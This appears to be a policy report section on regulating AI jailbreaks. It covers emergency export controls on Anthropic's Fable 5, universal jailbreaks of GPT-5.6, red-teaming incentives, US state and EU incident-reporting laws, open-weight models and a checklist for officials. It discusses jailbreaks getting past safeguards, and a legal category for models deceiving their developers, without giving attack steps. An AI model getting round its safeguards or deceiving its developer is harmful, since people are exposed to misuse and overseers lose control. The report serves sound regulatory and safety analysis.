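Any emergency order should come with a reason, an expiry date and conditions for lifting it. The government didn't publish the June order or its legal basis when it acted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the government most likely relied on a 2018 export law, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department has used such letters fairly regularly for chip exports to China, but never this broadly. Just Security recommends that the department say publicly what the threat is, what steps would remove it, and whether other models could face the same treatment. Officials could do all this without describing the jailbreak.

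### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: looking for a consistent rule

The government forced Fable 5 off the market over a narrow finding. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, although the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. Several rules might explain the difference.

| Possible rule | Does it fit both cases? | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the most severe jailbreaks | No | GPT-5.6's were universal and Fable 5's was narrow |
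| Act if a known jailbreak still works on a released product | Yes | Nearly every released model has one |
| Act sooner if the model behind the safeguards is more dangerous | Possibly | Nothing published shows that Amazon's method reached the dangerous abilities |
| Act if the finding comes from outside an agreed testing process | Yes | It has little to do with danger |

The second rule is the most natural one, but it gives a lot of weight to whether anyone has reported a flaw yet. OpenAI had worked on fixing the institute's jailbreaks before launch, while Amazon's method worked on a product already on sale. The controls on Fable 5 ended once Anthropic had a classifier that blocked Amazon's method. The institute still expected more testing of GPT-5.6 to turn up similar jailbreaks, so even with the known ones fixed, there was a good chance that others remained.

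The third rule has some merit. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model. Officials could reasonably want more certainty about its safeguards than about a weaker model's.

The explanation could also be political. Just Security reports speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had named a supply chain risk in February.

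I would apply the formula above to both models, regardless of who found the jailbreak. For Fable 5, officials would have had an independent tester run Amazon's requests on other models. If the results matched Anthropic's, they would have set a deadline for a fix and left the model on sale. For GPT-5.6, they would have wanted the institute to attack the final safeguards again before a full public release, because some of the institute's jailbreaks had let the model complete long tasks such as developing exploits. This approach would treat Fable 5 more gently and GPT-5.6 more strictly. My conclusion could change if the government has unpublished evidence.

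Anthropic points out that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. It wants the rules written into regulation and applied equally to all frontier developers. The request is sensible, even though Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, since the government had just shut the company down.

### How penalties affect what developers look for

Suppose the state fined Marlow F million dollars whenever someone published a serious jailbreak of Tern 2. This seems like a good reason for Marlow to test more. Say there is a 50% chance that Tern 2 has a serious flaw, and a 40% chance that an outsider will find any such flaw and publish it. The expected fine is then 0.2F. Another round of red teaming costs $1 million and catches the flaw, if there is one, 60% of the time. Fixing it delays the launch, which costs $4 million. With the extra round, Marlow expects to pay,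 in millions of dollars,

1 + (0.5 × 0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 0.2F) = 2.2 + 0.08F

The extra round saves Marlow money only if the fine is above about $18 million. But Marlow could instead make researchers sign confidentiality agreements and threaten to sue those who publish. If this prevents three-quarters of publications, the expected fine falls to 0.05F at almost no cost, which is cheaper than testing however large the fine.

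A heavier fine for flaws the developer knew about would make this worse. Marlow could avoid the heavier fine by hiring testers only for the harms it expects to handle well, or by asking them to report by phone so that there is no written record.

If a break has no consequences, F is zero and the $2.2 million spent on the extra round is lost. Marlow might pay for it anyway out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but its less careful rivals would launch sooner and spend less.

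Regulators can avoid much of this by punishing developers more heavily for hiding a flaw than for finding one. A developer that finds, reports and fixes a flaw should be better off than one that never looked. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

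Protecting whistleblowers also helps. California protects employees who handle safety risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities. Outside contractors do much of the red teaming, but according to a California State Assembly analysis, the legislature removed contractors from this protection before passing the bill.

### Four kinds of rule

A regulator can write rules about outcomes, process, truthfulness or a minimum level of security.

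Outcome rules penalise the developer when a break happens or someone gets hurt. They're simple to enforce, but whether a developer is penalised depends heavily on luck and on how popular the model is. They make more sense for harm, where victims need compensation, than for jailbreaks that hurt nobody.

Process rules require developers to take certain steps, such as hiring outside testers or retesting after every change to the safeguards. Officials can check this before anything goes wrong, but they mostly end up checking how much effort the developer made. If a rule requires 1,000 hours of red teaming, some developers will buy the cheapest 1,000 hours that count.

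Under truthfulness rules, the regulator punishes false claims about safety, so it doesn't have to decide how much testing is enough. Marlow could release Tern 2 after 60 hours of biology testing, as long as it didn't claim that the model was secure against misuse. But a developer can comply by saying nothing, as DeepSeek did about V4-Pro's resistance to jailbreaks. These rules work only if developers also have to disclose what they tested.

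Regulators could set a floor by making something like FAR.AI's Minimal Standard compulsory for capable models. Anyone with the attack set can rerun the test, and the result doesn't depend on which hobbyist happens to find a jailbreak. But the test goes out of date quickly, and developers may train their models against the exact attacks in it, so the regulator would have to keep some attacks secret and add new ones often.

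I would start by requiring developers to do a minimum amount of testing, describe it truthfully, and disclose what it covered on a form like the one for Tern 2. Together, these rules would cover developers that test almost nothing and those that exaggerate their testing. Process rules are worth the burden for the few most dangerous models.

### The law in December 2026

Current laws combine rules about process with rules about truthfulness, and developers write much of the process themselves. Three US states have passed similar laws on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The State of California's *SB 53* (2025) was the first. The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act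 for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* followed in July. Illinois is the only state that requires yearly independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard.

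Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The US federal government has only an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (June 2026).

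| | Must developers report a jailbreak that harmed nobody? | Must they disclose the scope of red teaming? | What can the authority do afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Only in summary | Sue for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | No, unless the state adds a rule | Only in summary | Add reporting rules, and sue for up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
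| Illinois, from 2027, with audits from 2028 | No | Publicly in summary, but auditors see unredacted versions | Ask for the redacted audit report, and sue for the same sums as New York |
| EU | Not as an incident, but a serious one may require an updated safety report | To the regulator, under the code | Demand information, access, fixes or withdrawal, and fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US executive order | No | No | Nothing new |

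#### Reporting a jailbreak

The state laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or injury, one after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The fourth requires no harm, but it applies when a model deceives its own developer. The student who found Tern 2's biology jailbreak tricked the model, so the developer had no reportable incident.

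The definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a human criminal write ransomware therefore seems to fall outside it, whatever the damage. The definition is stricter than Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 in one respect. It exempts information only if it is publicly available from a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so showing that Kimi gives the same answer wouldn't be enough.

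The deadline for reporting a qualifying incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. In all three, it is 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

Earlier drafts were broader. The California State Assembly analysis records that amendments limited some categories to incidents that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. An older version on the New York State Senate's site required only demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, a standard that a severe jailbreak might have met. New York's final act still allows its new AI office to consider additional reporting requirements, and reports of severe universal jailbreaks would be a good first addition.

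The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the reporting form. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, so a harmless jailbreak doesn't qualify, but a single death can, which is a much lower threshold than 50. Under the code, a developer also has to update its safety report to the EU's AI Office if it has reason to think that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety, as a universal biology jailbreak easily could.

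#### Disclosing what the testers did

In the three states, large developers must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third parties were involved. Marlow could probably comply by writing that outside experts had tested the biology safeguards and found no jailbreaks. Readers wouldn't learn how few testers there were or how little they knew about jailbreaking. A developer that redacts anything must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years, which could help a later inquiry.

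An Illinois auditor will see the unredacted documents, while the state gets only a redacted report. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or receive payment that depends on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer followed the law and its own safety framework, and doesn't have to attack the model. A developer with a lax framework could therefore pass every year with weak safeguards.

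The EU's code goes further by requiring a safety report that describes the evaluations and the access and resources testers had, but the public gets at most a summary of it.

#### Powers after a break

None of the three state laws lets regulators order a fix or withdraw a model. The attorney general can sue a large developer that made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failed to report an incident or didn't follow its own framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. So a break could lead to a penalty if it revealed that the developer had skipped a test it promised in its framework, but the penalty would be for skipping the test.

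The European Commission has much stronger powers. *Article 93* of the AI Act lets it request fixes if its own evaluation of a model has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion. The Commission plans to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its powers only if those fail. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that officials can use a structured dialogue to ask about internal testing and safeguards before they request access to the model. Asking questions before imposing limits suits most breaks but may be too slow for the worst ones.

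The US executive order provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. The order doesn't mention testing safeguards, and its new clearinghouse is for flaws in ordinary software. The order states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5, and the Center for American Progress argues that such steps amount to a licensing system anyway.

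Anthropic has since promised the government early access to its safeguards as well as its models, and staff to help with the testing. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) links this new willingness partly to the company's plans to sell shares to the public, which the threat of another shutdown could have harmed. A promise made under such pressure is a weak substitute for a law that covers every developer.

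### Models whose weights anyone can download

Most of these remedies work only if the developer still controls the model. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall or patch the copies. An emergency order can stop new downloads from official sources and restrict the companies that host the model, but anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can keep running it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight models, so the developer may also be outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

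A public jailbreak of a hosted model works until the developer fixes it, but a jailbreak of a downloaded model works for as long as people keep their copies.

The regulator therefore has to make the main decision before release, based on how much help the model gives without its safeguards. The developer can measure this by removing them itself. If the unprotected model gives a novice no serious help with a weapon, a later jailbreak hardly matters. If it does give such help, no amount of red teaming of its refusals can justify publishing the weights. A developer that isn't sure can first offer the model as a hosted service for a few months, while it can still fix or withdraw the model.

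After a break, officials can ask hosting companies to add classifiers and warn likely targets, such as the maintainers of vulnerable software. An inquiry should focus on whether the developer tested the unprotected model and what those tests showed. The state laws cover open weights because they define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification. But they exempt any model trained with less than 10^26 operations, however dangerous it is.

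One benefit of open weights is that no order can switch them off. A hospital running its own copy of a model wouldn't have lost access overnight the way Fable 5's customers did. Regulators should weigh the loss of benefits like this when they consider restricting a release.

### Questions for the first week

The first seven questions are for deciding on an emergency limit, and most of them need answers within a day or two. The rest can wait until the end of the week.

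1. Has someone independent reproduced the jailbreak on the product people are using now?
2. What does it give an attacker that other models and public tools don't? Someone should run the same requests on several of them.
3. Does it work on tasks that its finder didn't choose?
4. Who has the method, and can anyone download the model's weights?
5. Has anyone misused it, and how many planted attacks did the developer's search of its logs catch?
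6. When will the developer have a fix, and who outside the company will attack it?
7. What is the narrowest limit that would work until then, what would it cost harmless users, and when will it expire?
8. Has the developer kept the old safeguards, the logs and the testers' reports? Officials should ask it to preserve these on the first day, even if they don't read them until later.
9. Does the method work on other companies' models, and has anyone warned those companies?
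10. Did the testing before release cover this model, harm and product, and does the jailbreak work on the version the testers attacked?
11. Did any tester report a flaw like this before launch, and if so, who decided to accept it?
12. What did the developer tell the public about its safeguards, and do its records support that?
13. Which legal duty might the developer have broken? If nobody can name one, there is no case for a penalty yet.
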